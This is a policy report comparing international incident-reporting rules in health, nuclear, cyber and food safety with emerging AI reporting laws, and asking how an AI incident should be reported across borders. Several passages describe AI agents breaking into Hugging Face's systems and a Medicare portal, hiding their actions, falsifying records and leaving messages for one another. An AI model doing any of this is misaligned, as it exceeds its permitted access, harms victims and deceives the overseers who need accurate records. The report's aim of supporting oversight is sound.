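If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the hospital sends a progress report instead, and then the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The response team should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible and offer advice if the hospital asks for it, which gives the hospital more reason to report. Under the directive, notifying does not in itself increase the hospital's liability, although the hospital can still be liable for the incident.

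A recital in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* says governments should not let reporting distract organisations from handling the incident. The early warning helps because it is short. A hospital can write down its suspicions in minutes and leave the root cause for the final report.

Where appropriate, the national authority must inform other affected EU countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "without undue delay", while protecting the hospital's security and commercial interests. The directive sets no deadline in hours for this step, so a hospital that meets its own 24-hour deadline can't be sure how soon the warning will reach another country.

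An AI agent could also make the early warning misleading. The hospital might see connections from a government network in country A and report a suspected malicious act when the real cause was a badly configured test. Hugging Face made a similar mistake when it reported its intrusion to law enforcement. A box for "possibly an AI agent acting without instructions" would be easy to add and would at least prompt the recipient to ask AI developers.

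The EU has since extended the pattern to manufacturers of digital products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Cyber Resilience Act requires them, from 11 September 2026, to send an early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours and a final report later. Manufacturers send the early warning to a national response team and ENISA through one platform, so ENISA does not rely on the team to pass it on.

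Cyber defenders also have a convention for how far a warning may travel. The Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of incident response teams maintains, uses four main labels. A sender picks one before sending the message:

- Red limits the information to the individual recipients.
- Amber allows them to share it with people in their organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
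- Green allows sharing within a wider community, such as other security teams, but not with the public.
- Clear sets no limit.

A national response team's clients include the organisations it serves. If country A sent the hospital warning to C's team under an amber label, the team could call the hospital straight away. Under a red label, it would have to ask A first. The colours do not indicate whether the information is true, so a tester might mark the server address amber and the full transcript red, and write "we have not confirmed the intrusion" on both.

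### Food: 48 days with a laboratory result

EU countries warn one another about unsafe food through the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF). *Components, networks and contact points* (2019), a chapter of the regulation that governs RASFF, gives national contact points 48 hours to send an alert after receiving a report of a risk. Missing information must not unduly delay the alert. The European Commission then verifies and forwards it within 24 hours. Outside office hours, the sender must also announce the alert by calling an emergency number.

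The same European Union regulation defines a separate category, the "news notification", for notifications that have an informal source, contain unverified information or concern a product not yet identified. Later messages about the same risk are "follow-up notifications" to the original, so officials can see that several messages concern one event. This reduces the danger of circular reporting.

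In its working instructions, the European Commission (2018) tells senders to use a shared mailbox instead of a personal one and to obtain proof that the recipient has taken note of the message. It notes that an automatic acknowledgement of receipt does not prove that anybody read the message.

Despite all this, the system's best-known late warning came in 2017, when traces of fipronil, an insecticide that farms may not use on food-producing animals, turned up in eggs across Europe. The 2019 regulation did not yet apply, but a Commission spokeswoman said countries were legally obliged to report threats to human health immediately, according to Medical Xpress' *EU says Belgium took weeks to notify tainted egg discovery* (2017).

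The dates come mainly from a speech by the EU's health commissioner in FoodNavigator's *Almost 600 fipronil alerts in RASFF* (2017) and from the Belgian agriculture minister's account in VRT NWS's *Agriculture Minister angry with Dutch*. The German step appears in yumda's *Health assessment of the first analysis results on fipronil levels in foods*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | The Dutch food authority learned that farms were using fipronil illegally in poultry |
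| 2 June 2017 | Belgian authorities learned of fipronil in eggs from a Belgian producer |
| Mid-June | The Belgian food agency suspected that the contamination came from the Netherlands |
| 19 June | The Belgian minister's office asked the Dutch government for an explanation |
| 6 July | Belgium sent the Netherlands a formal request through an EU system for mutual assistance |
| 20 July | Belgium sent an alert to all EU countries |
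| 30 July | Germany's risk assessment institute made its own assessment, starting from the alert |

Belgium took 48 days to send the alert. During that time, it investigated and stopped several companies from selling eggs. Its questions to the Netherlands were a poor substitute for an alert, which would have gone to every EU country at once. The Belgian minister complained that the Dutch took more than a month to answer the June request.

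The Belgian food agency (FASFC) gave several reasons for its silence on fipronil. In FoodNavigator's *Belgium aware of fipronil in June* (2017), a spokesperson cited test results well below EU limits and a criminal investigation, which Belgian law forbids officials to discuss. The agency also says in *Illegal use of Fipronil* that the contamination initially seemed to affect a single farm.

The low test results are hard to reconcile with the first sample, which the minister said contained 0.91 mg of fipronil, presumably per kilogram. That is 182 times the EU's legal residue limit of 0.005 mg/kg and above 0.72 mg/kg, the Commission's later threshold for a possible acute health risk. The agency may have been describing other farms, most of which probably had much less fipronil in their eggs. When Belgium finally reported, officials classed the notice as an alert because a consumer's estimated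 short-term intake could exceed the safe dose, as PoultryMed's *The 2017 RASFF annual report* explains.

The criminal investigation was a better reason to withhold the suspects' names than to withhold news of the contamination. A notice saying that fipronil had been found in eggs and that the source was not yet known would have told the suspects little, especially once Belgium had started blocking farms. An AI developer whose incident is under police investigation could likewise disclose the incident without naming suspects.

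The Dutch had less evidence. The head of their food agency called the tip anonymous in Medical Xpress (2017), and said nothing at the time suggested fipronil in eggs. But the tip was right about the farms, and laboratories later found fipronil in samples kept since September 2016. A message in the news category would have suited this claim, because it lets other countries investigate without requiring the sender to vouch for the claim.

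The health damage was small. The Belgian agency had to recall only one batch from consumers over a health risk, and that risk was long-term. Producers suffered more, as 106 Belgian farms were blocked and more than 77 million eggs were destroyed. Many of those losses would have occurred even with an early alert, because the eggs were illegal either way. The stronger argument for an early alert is that Belgium could not know in June how little harm the eggs would do in other countries.

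Once the alert was out, other countries needed very little information to start work. The German institute complained about how little it had received, but assessed the risk to German consumers using official German test results, which reached 0.45 mg/kg. By mid-September, countries had sent almost 600 follow-ups to the original notification. The European Commission (2018) called this the most intensive exchange of information in the system's history.

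### What the rules have in common

All of these systems start with a brief early notice and require the sender to add to it later. Their triggers use words such as "may", "likely" or "capable of", so a sender does not need to prove harm before reporting. The sender first reports what people on the spot can usually find out quickly, such as what happened, when and where. The sender can give an assumed cause or report the cause later.

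In 2017 EU countries sent more than two follow-ups for each original food notification (9,117 follow-ups to 3,832 originals), according to Food Safety News' *Fipronil and Salmonella lead notifications in RASFF report*. Linking reports is also useful in American aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in a federal database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Duplicates can therefore be valuable if someone files them together and compares the details.

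The systems differ more in how they check reports. WHO must seek verification from the country concerned before acting on a rumour, whereas the IAEA simply forwards a government's notice. The IAEA's approach seems better for an intrusion that may still be under way, because the hospital can check its own servers more quickly than country B can question the developer. WHO's approach would suit a rumour that accuses a particular company or person, since the accusation could do lasting damage even if the sender withdrew it.

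The rules' effect on behaviour is harder to judge. China and Belgium both had a duty to inform others promptly, and both were late. Two cases are too few to show how often countries comply, but a deadline alone does not ensure prompt reporting when the sender has a reason to keep investigating.

### Does the comparison work for AI?

Specialists can sequence a virus, measure radiation and measure the concentration of a contaminant in food, but they have no comparable instrument for dangerous AI behaviour. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine American industries, found no generally agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and considered the investigation of such incidents immature. The US agencies' definition of a control incident is an improvement, but other countries have not adopted it as a common standard.

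The lack of a measuring instrument is a bigger problem for some AI incidents than for others. If an agent breaks into a server, investigators can use the same logs and network addresses as after any other intrusion, so the NIS2 sequence would work with few changes. When OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in May, there was no victim with server records to compare, and experts could have disagreed about whether the messages were dangerous. For such cases, a short questionnaire like the one in the health rules might be more practical than a measurement. The questions could cover whether the agent left its test environment, hid what it was doing or affected anyone outside the company, and any two yes answers could require a notice. Nobody has tested such a questionnaire on real AI incidents, and the threshold of two is only a guess.

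A good instrument doesn't guarantee a prompt warning either. Belgium had a laboratory result at the start and still waited 48 days.

The evidence in AI cases is also much harder for outsiders to obtain. Sweden could measure fallout without Soviet permission, and Germany could test its own eggs. A foreign government cannot sample an unreleased model running on a company's computers, and the company may regard the transcripts as trade secrets. A nuclear warning can be useful with only a place and a time, but a government can search servers in its own country only if the early notice includes something to look for, such as an address or an account name.

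Companies may be reluctant to supply such details if they expect a fine. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems manage to serve both learning and punishment, because the threat of penalties discourages people from coming forward. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two. NIS2 protects only the act of reporting, not the conduct that led to the incident.

AI behaviour may also fail to recur. An outbreak keeps producing patients whom doctors can examine, and radioactive fallout can remain measurable for years. An agent may behave dangerously in one run and normally in the next thirty, and its developer may replace the model within weeks. Preserving evidence could help. In the fipronil case, eggs kept since September 2016 allowed investigators to establish the following year that the contamination was old. Stored logs and a copy of the exact model version could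 serve the same purpose for AI, although agents sometimes falsify their own records. A developer that sends an early notice should therefore also promise to preserve this material.

None of the deadlines was designed for software that acts at machine speed. The agents were in Hugging Face's production systems for about two days, so a warning sent at the end of a 24-hour limit could have arrived halfway through the attack. The nuclear convention's requirement to notify "forthwith" is a better model for an ongoing intrusion.

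The nuclear convention also puts the duty to report where it is most useful, on the country where the danger started. A law like NIS2, which puts the duty on the victim, would not have helped in the Medicare portal case even if Australia had had one, because the victim did not know about the breach. A duty on the US could have helped, but only if OpenAI had told the US government what it knew. International rules of this kind therefore depend on domestic rules that require companies to report to their own governments.

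The table compares the rules themselves, not how well countries follow them.

| | Health: International Health Regulations | Nuclear: 1986 convention | Cyber: NIS2 | Food: RASFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write first | The government where the event occurs | The government with jurisdiction over the facility or activity | The affected organisation | The national contact point that hears of the risk |
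| Trigger | An event that may be an international health emergency | An actual or likely release that may affect another country's safety | An incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | A serious risk that may require rapid action in another country |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after becoming aware | 48 hours after hearing of the risk |
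| First recipient | WHO | The IAEA and countries that may be affected | National response team or competent authority | European Commission, which forwards alerts within 24 hours |
| Unconfirmed information | Governments consult WHO when they know too little to decide; WHO seeks verification of rumours | Governments send available data and may include an assumed cause | The early warning can state suspicions | Alerts may be incomplete; unverified claims have their own category |
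| After the first message | Continuing updates to WHO | Further data at intervals and answers to affected countries | Fuller notification at 72 hours, final report a month later, notice to other affected EU countries | Follow-ups linked to the original notification |

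## When must an AI developer report, and does the report go abroad?

By the end of 2026, developers of the most advanced AI models had to report some incidents to authorities in the European Union and California, and New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European rules can make an American company report to a European authority, because they apply to anyone who puts AI on the European market. But none of these laws clearly requires a company to warn a government or a victim elsewhere. Several incidents from the summer of 2026 also probably fell below the American thresholds for reporting.

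### The duties and their deadlines

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, Article 73, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as safety components of regulated products. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the EU country where it occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* indicates that, since the amendments of July 2026, some reports may go instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Article 73 will probably matter little for now because, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the rules for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components.

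The Act's other duty, which already applies, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to pose such a risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for meeting the duty, and regulators will assume that developers who follow it comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026, around the time OpenAI was documenting the Medicare breach.

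California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It gives developers 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the act's 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's.

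| Rule | Trigger | When the clock starts | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A serious incident that the system caused or is reasonably likely to have caused | Immediately once a link is reasonably likely; the outer limit runs from awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 if it may have caused a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority or the AI Office |
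| EU Code of Practice (most advanced general-purpose models) | A serious incident that the developer knows or reasonably suspects its model caused | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an "appropriate" authority for the 24-hour report |
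| New York, RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | A determination that it happened, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; an "appropriate" authority for the 24-hour report |

China's best-known AI reporting rules deal with content. Regulations from 2023 require providers to promptly remove and report unlawful AI-generated material, and separate rules on synthetic media require a "timely" report to the internet regulator. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, notes that the 2023 regulations are not directly tied to catastrophic events. China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents would be more relevant to an AI agent that hacked into a hospital's systems.

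The United States has no comparable federal statute. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found bills and recommendations, as well as 2024 White House memoranda requiring government contractors to report serious AI incidents. After the Medicare breach, Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty to report. Officials had not yet designed a process for the immediate disclosure that the White House task force demanded in October 2026.

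Both state laws let a developer comply with an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead, once the state has approved that standard. New York would still get a copy of each report when the federal authorities did. California's reporting section does not require a copy, so a new federal standard could leave California's officials knowing less than they do now.

### When does the clock start?

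Suppose that on 1 March a developer in country B sees a log suggesting that some agent has entered a hospital. On 4 March it learns that the agent was running its own model, and has good reason to believe the intrusion was real. On 10 March the hospital confirms it. If the incident is serious enough to count under each set of rules, the deadlines are:

- Under the EU Code, 9 March for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 6 March if the agent caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.
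- In New York, 7 March.
- In California, 19 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it had good reason to believe in it, or 25 March if discovery requires confirmation. The reporting section does not explain which.

The EU and New York deadlines would therefore pass before the hospital had confirmed anything. This is intentional, since both sets of rules accept a reasonable belief or suspicion as grounds for a report. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, but the deadline runs from when the developer becomes "aware" of its model's involvement. A cautious lawyer could argue that suspicion is different from awareness.

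New York's test depends on the facts a company has learned, whatever its executives conclude from them. The law was not yet in effect in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, and no court has interpreted it. If it had applied and the messages had counted as a critical safety incident, a court might have started the 72-hour reporting period when staff saw them, even if the company's leaders did not grasp what they meant. Companies therefore have a good reason to get worrying observations to someone who understands them.

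SB 53's main reporting deadline is 15 days from the discovery of an incident, although an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as 15 days from the incident itself. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after the Hugging Face attack, more than 15 days after the agent had broken in, so a deadline counted from the incident would have passed before the company had anything to report. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it does nothing to make a company look for incidents.

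### What counts as an incident?

The definition may matter more than the deadline. According to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
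- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing something on a short list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. California uses the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

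The Medicare breach injured nobody, so a developer could reasonably conclude that New York's law would not have required a report. The Hugging Face attack is less clear. The agents hid some of their actions and falsified records, which might count as deception, but OpenAI could have disputed whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe. In the hospital case, an agent that had entered the network but not yet hurt a patient would probably meet the definition only if it had also deceived its developer.

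The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, which weakens the rule. A developer that feared an agent was about to switch off a hospital's equipment might have no legal duty to tell anyone until the agent had hurt somebody.

The EU Code is broader. A serious cybersecurity breach must be reported even if nobody is injured. If a developer had regarded the Medicare incident as such a breach and documented it on 12 August, it would have had to report it by 17 August. The measure that sets the deadlines sets no requirement about where the victim must be. The report would have gone to Brussels, not to Services Australia. The Code also covers development before a model goes on sale, but it is less clear whether it covers a prototype the company never intends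 to release, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face attack.

### What can the first report leave out?

Under the Code, developers can send a report before they understand the cause. According to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report should include the approximate dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer provides this information to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet know. It can add the root cause and any related pattern of near-misses later.

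Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. Under the Commission's draft guidance for Article 73, the provider could not change the system in a way that might affect the later analysis without telling the authorities.

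The American forms are much shorter. The developer fills in the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved its own internal use of the model. An engineer could write most of this in half an hour, though a lawyer might need longer for the reasons. In both states the developer "may" file an amended report if it learns more, but the reporting sections don't require it to correct a first report that turns out to be wrong.

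New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The signatories of the Code also recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither protection gives the developer a reason to correct its report promptly, so an agency that passes on a report should ask whether the developer still stands by it.

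### May the agency send the report abroad?

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services or Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The reporting section does not list foreign authorities as recipients, though it does not expressly forbid telling them. A California official who wanted to warn country C would probably have to send the report to the federal government and rely on officials there to forward it. The California official must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

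New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, considering factors such as severity and continuing risk. The Act does not define this phrase or mention foreign governments. An official could plausibly read it to include a hospital regulator in country C, or just as plausibly refuse to send anything outside the United States. Neither state imposes a duty to forward reports, even when the victim is abroad.

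California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a foreign agency can't get them with a records request. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. These summaries may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but they will come too late to help a hospital close an account.

The 24-hour rule may offer a more direct route. The developer must disclose the danger to "an authority" that is appropriate to the incident, and that authority does not have to be in the United States. If patients in country C are in danger, C's police or cyber agency would seem the most appropriate. But a company lawyer might well decide that calling the local American police is safer, and nothing in the text suggests otherwise.

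Foreigners can also report incidents themselves, because both states accept reports from the public and the reporting sections do not require the person reporting to be a resident. The tester in country A or the hospital could fill in the form. The agencies must review reports from developers, but they only "may" review reports from the public.

EU law requires some cross-border reporting. When Article 73 applies, an American or German provider must report harm in France to the French authorities, or in some cases to the AI Office, without first going through its own government. The AI Office, which also receives reports under the Code, serves all 27 member states. The Code's reporting measures name no recipient outside the EU.

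Whether the AI Office can send a report to Australia depends on the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act, which the Code applies to everything developers submit. Authorities should protect trade secrets, intellectual property and security interests, among other things, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions within these limits. An address and a time would rarely be trade secrets, so confidentiality is a better reason to withhold a transcript than to withhold a short warning with those details.

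### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Companies also share information privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, which they have so far tried out among six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards
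- threats to models, such as people trying to steal or manipulate them
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

An agent that enters a hospital only partly fits these categories. The companies could discuss the ability it displayed or a flaw in its safeguards, but the agreement's category of threats covers threats to AI models, not threats from them.

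The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, including model evaluations, safety research, better monitoring and finding weaknesses in their own systems. The incident response category is for preparing plans in advance, and none of the nine expressly covers warning an outside victim or a government. If Google learned through the Forum how another company's agent had reached the hospital, it could strengthen its own test network, but it might need permission to call the hospital. Originator control has the same drawback in intelligence sharing.

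The restrictions are understandable because competing companies are more likely to admit a weakness if the others can't use the information to win customers. The Forum also had to make sure the exchange complied with competition law. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its May 2026 brief gives no examples. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute said the details of how the agreement was used were unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which was not among the six companies, systematically shared incident data with others in the industry.

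The Forum plans to bring in more AI companies and to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". It has not named the governments or given a date. Even if the plan succeeds, a country with no large AI developer may not be an obvious partner.

### Should deadlines leave time for analysis?

The Forum wants reporting deadlines to leave time for thorough analysis. A deadline that assumes the developer has already found the root cause or measured the full impact will lead to a premature and unreliable report or place an unrealistic burden on the company. The Forum adds that a duty to report does not give the recipient the capacity to respond.

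Events in 2026 partly support the Forum's objection. A rule requiring the agents' motive within 72 hours would have put OpenAI's mistaken first explanation of the Hugging Face attack in an official file. But no deadline described here requires the root cause in the first report. The objection therefore applies to badly written reporting forms, which the Code shows how to avoid.

The Forum's argument is stronger when applied to classification. Developers must explain on New York's form why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer may have to decide within three days whether its model deceived anyone in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe, which experts could debate for months. If developers reported what happened and the agency classified it, the state could keep the same deadline with less guesswork.

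The Forum also warns against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report. If one developer tells another about a flaw in both companies' models, the second might then have a reasonable belief that it has had an incident, and would have to report it within 72 hours. Some companies would refuse to receive such information, or the first might stop sharing it. A narrow exemption could prevent this, but an overly broad one would let companies keep bad news inside the Forum indefinitely.

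Regulators argue that early reports may give someone time to prevent harm. The New York legislature found that timely reports keep public authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says that incident reports allow authorities to take timely corrective measures. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection among the duty's aims. No country has yet published evidence that reporting achieves these aims for AI.

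Another argument is that evidence disappears. The Code's signatories accept that information about an incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident. A short deadline helps if it prompts someone to save the logs, but a duty to save them automatically would help more. Once developers have gathered incident information, the Code requires them to keep it for at least five years.

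Wei and Heim provide some indirect support for reporting before a developer has all the facts. They cite a study of a hospital emergency department in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers also found some. Information about AI incidents may be just as scattered, so a developer that spends two more weeks analysing its own logs may still lack information that the victim could give it in a phone call.

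Short deadlines that allow incomplete reports therefore seem better than long ones, provided that the developer has to fill the gaps later. The Code follows this approach most fully. California allows 15 days for a four-part form, and it is hard to see why writing one would take that long.

### What developers promise

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight AI developers had said about reporting incidents and notifying governments. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though these companies may have had procedures that they kept private.

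Two of the companies had promised to tell governments about dangerous capabilities, which is different from reporting an event. Anthropic said it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Anthropic's promise mentioned only the American government, while Google DeepMind's could include other governments but left that choice to the company. The comparison found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

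The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute in a survey that it had set up 24-hour communication procedures and contact points with relevant government agencies for particular risks, such as cyberattacks. Z.ai did not specify which country's agencies it meant, but its answer was more specific than anything in the comparison from the American companies.

OpenAI has since gone further, telling the Australian inquiry after the summer of 2026 that it now notifies affected parties immediately. It had also promised a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Under the commitment to notify affected parties, a foreign government is told when the victim is one of its agencies, as in Australia. If the victim is a private hospital, OpenAI could meet that commitment by telling only the hospital, and the national cyber agency might never learn that other hospitals were at risk. Anthropic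 and Google also disclosed incidents that summer, but disclosing one incident does not commit a company to telling a foreign government about the next.

Laws in California and New York could make such promises more reliable. Both states require large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and both can fine developers that don't follow their own frameworks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. A company that promised in its framework to warn an affected country within 24 hours would therefore risk a fine if it took longer. But neither state requires the framework to mention foreign governments, so a company could avoid that risk by leaving the promise out.

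## What should AI safety institutes send one another?

AI safety institutes regularly exchange research and testing methods. By November 2026 several governments had also promised to share news of serious AI incidents sooner, but they did not specify what the tester in country A should send or whom the tester should call. Researchers have made more specific proposals about what institutes should share and when an incident needs an international response.

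### What the institutes have agreed

The institutes' main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

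The new name describes the work fairly well. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the members' first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping logs. Good logs would help a tester reconstruct an incident, but the guidance covers running tests, not warning other countries. The Canadian institute has separately argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, while withholding details that would help someone misuse a model. That approach would also suit incident reports.

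Some members also have bilateral agreements. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says that Australia and the UK aim to share information on "emerging AI capabilities and risks". The Australian Government also says that Australia's agreement with Canada covers information on risks and evaluations, among other things. An official could reasonably treat an incident report as information about a risk, but a general aim to share information does not specify how soon to send the report or whether to check it first.

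The UK and Canada went a little further in October 2026, when they agreed to improve their information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Intelligence services may therefore exchange sensitive reports about AI, even when an institute wrote them.

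The clearest support for sharing raw reports is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. They recognised the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of ...". A precursor signal comes before the harm, so an unconfirmed log could count as one. The signatories called rapid alert systems essential, but agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They mentioned the network of institutes in connection with evaluation, not alerts.

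Only four of the network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) signed the declaration. The US government did not, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau argues that voluntary commitments will fail without regulators to follow them up. He is probably right about companies, which may have a lot to lose by reporting themselves. Governments already exchange intelligence without a regulator forcing them to, so they are more likely to need an agreed form and a list of contacts than a regulator.

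On 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Wong wants to include near-misses that fall outside existing reporting duties, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said experts would hold follow-up talks but set no timetable (EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026)).

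Wong's model is aviation, where investigators study accidents and near-misses so that others can learn from them. A warning to the hospital has to go out before that kind of analysis is done. A pilot programme designed only for learning might collect good reports too late to help the first victim. Singapore seems to want both learning and early warning, since two weeks earlier it had said that it and several other countries were seeking early warning from AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

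The Hugging Face attack shows why the network may need its own rule on sharing reports. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, while Californian officials said it fell below their state's reporting threshold. The EU belongs to the network, so one member had an official report that others may not have had. The network's stated purposes do not settle whether that member should have passed it on.

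### Which information is safe to share?

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorted 14 kinds of information by whether the British and American institutes should give them to the rest of the network. These two institutes have unusually good access because leading AI companies operate in their countries. In her view, sharing can help countries agree on standards, trust one another more and avoid duplicating research. The main risks are that companies stop confiding in the institutes and that leaks help competitors or criminals.

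When a piece of information looks useful to share, officials would ask whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, they would share it by default. If either is yes, they would keep it off the network for now, though they could still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide uncertain cases individually. The table groups similar kinds of information.

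| Information | Main benefit | Main risk | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute, research plans | Less duplicated work | Low | Share by default |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Fewer conflicting demands on companies, fewer countries with lax rules | Low | Share by default |
| Testing software | More institutes can contribute | Low | Share by default |
| Definitions of AI incidents | Easier to build an international reporting system | Low | Share by default |
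| Unfinished research | Less duplicated work | Could reveal how to make models more capable | Case by case |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Better preparation | Could show criminals which models are worth stealing | Case by case |
| Detailed testing methods | More institutes can run the tests | Could help people bring out dangerous abilities | Case by case |
| Test results, shared after a model's release | A common view of what models can do | Could upset developers | Case by case |
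| Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Time to prepare for misuse of a stolen model | Could expose weaknesses and help thieves | Not by default |
| Test results or model access before release, model weights, trade secrets | Early knowledge of new models | Could help competitors and cost the institute the developer's trust | Not by default |

Only two of Thurnherr's 14 kinds of information deal with incidents. She says institutes should share their definitions of incidents freely, but should not share reports of cyber incidents at AI companies by default. She worries about attacks on the companies, because a detailed report could show others how to steal a model. She did the research in 2024, two years before these companies' agents began breaking into other people's servers, and has no category for such break-ins.

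Her two questions still work if the tester asks them about each part of the report. The tester can then send the hospital's name, the server address and the time to any country, but the full transcript only to trusted partners. A released model's name is also harmless, but an unreleased model's name might be commercially sensitive, so the tester could use a code name that the developer recognises.

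Thurnherr similarly suggests that institutes could share less detailed reports of cyber incidents, and that future research should divide her categories more finely.

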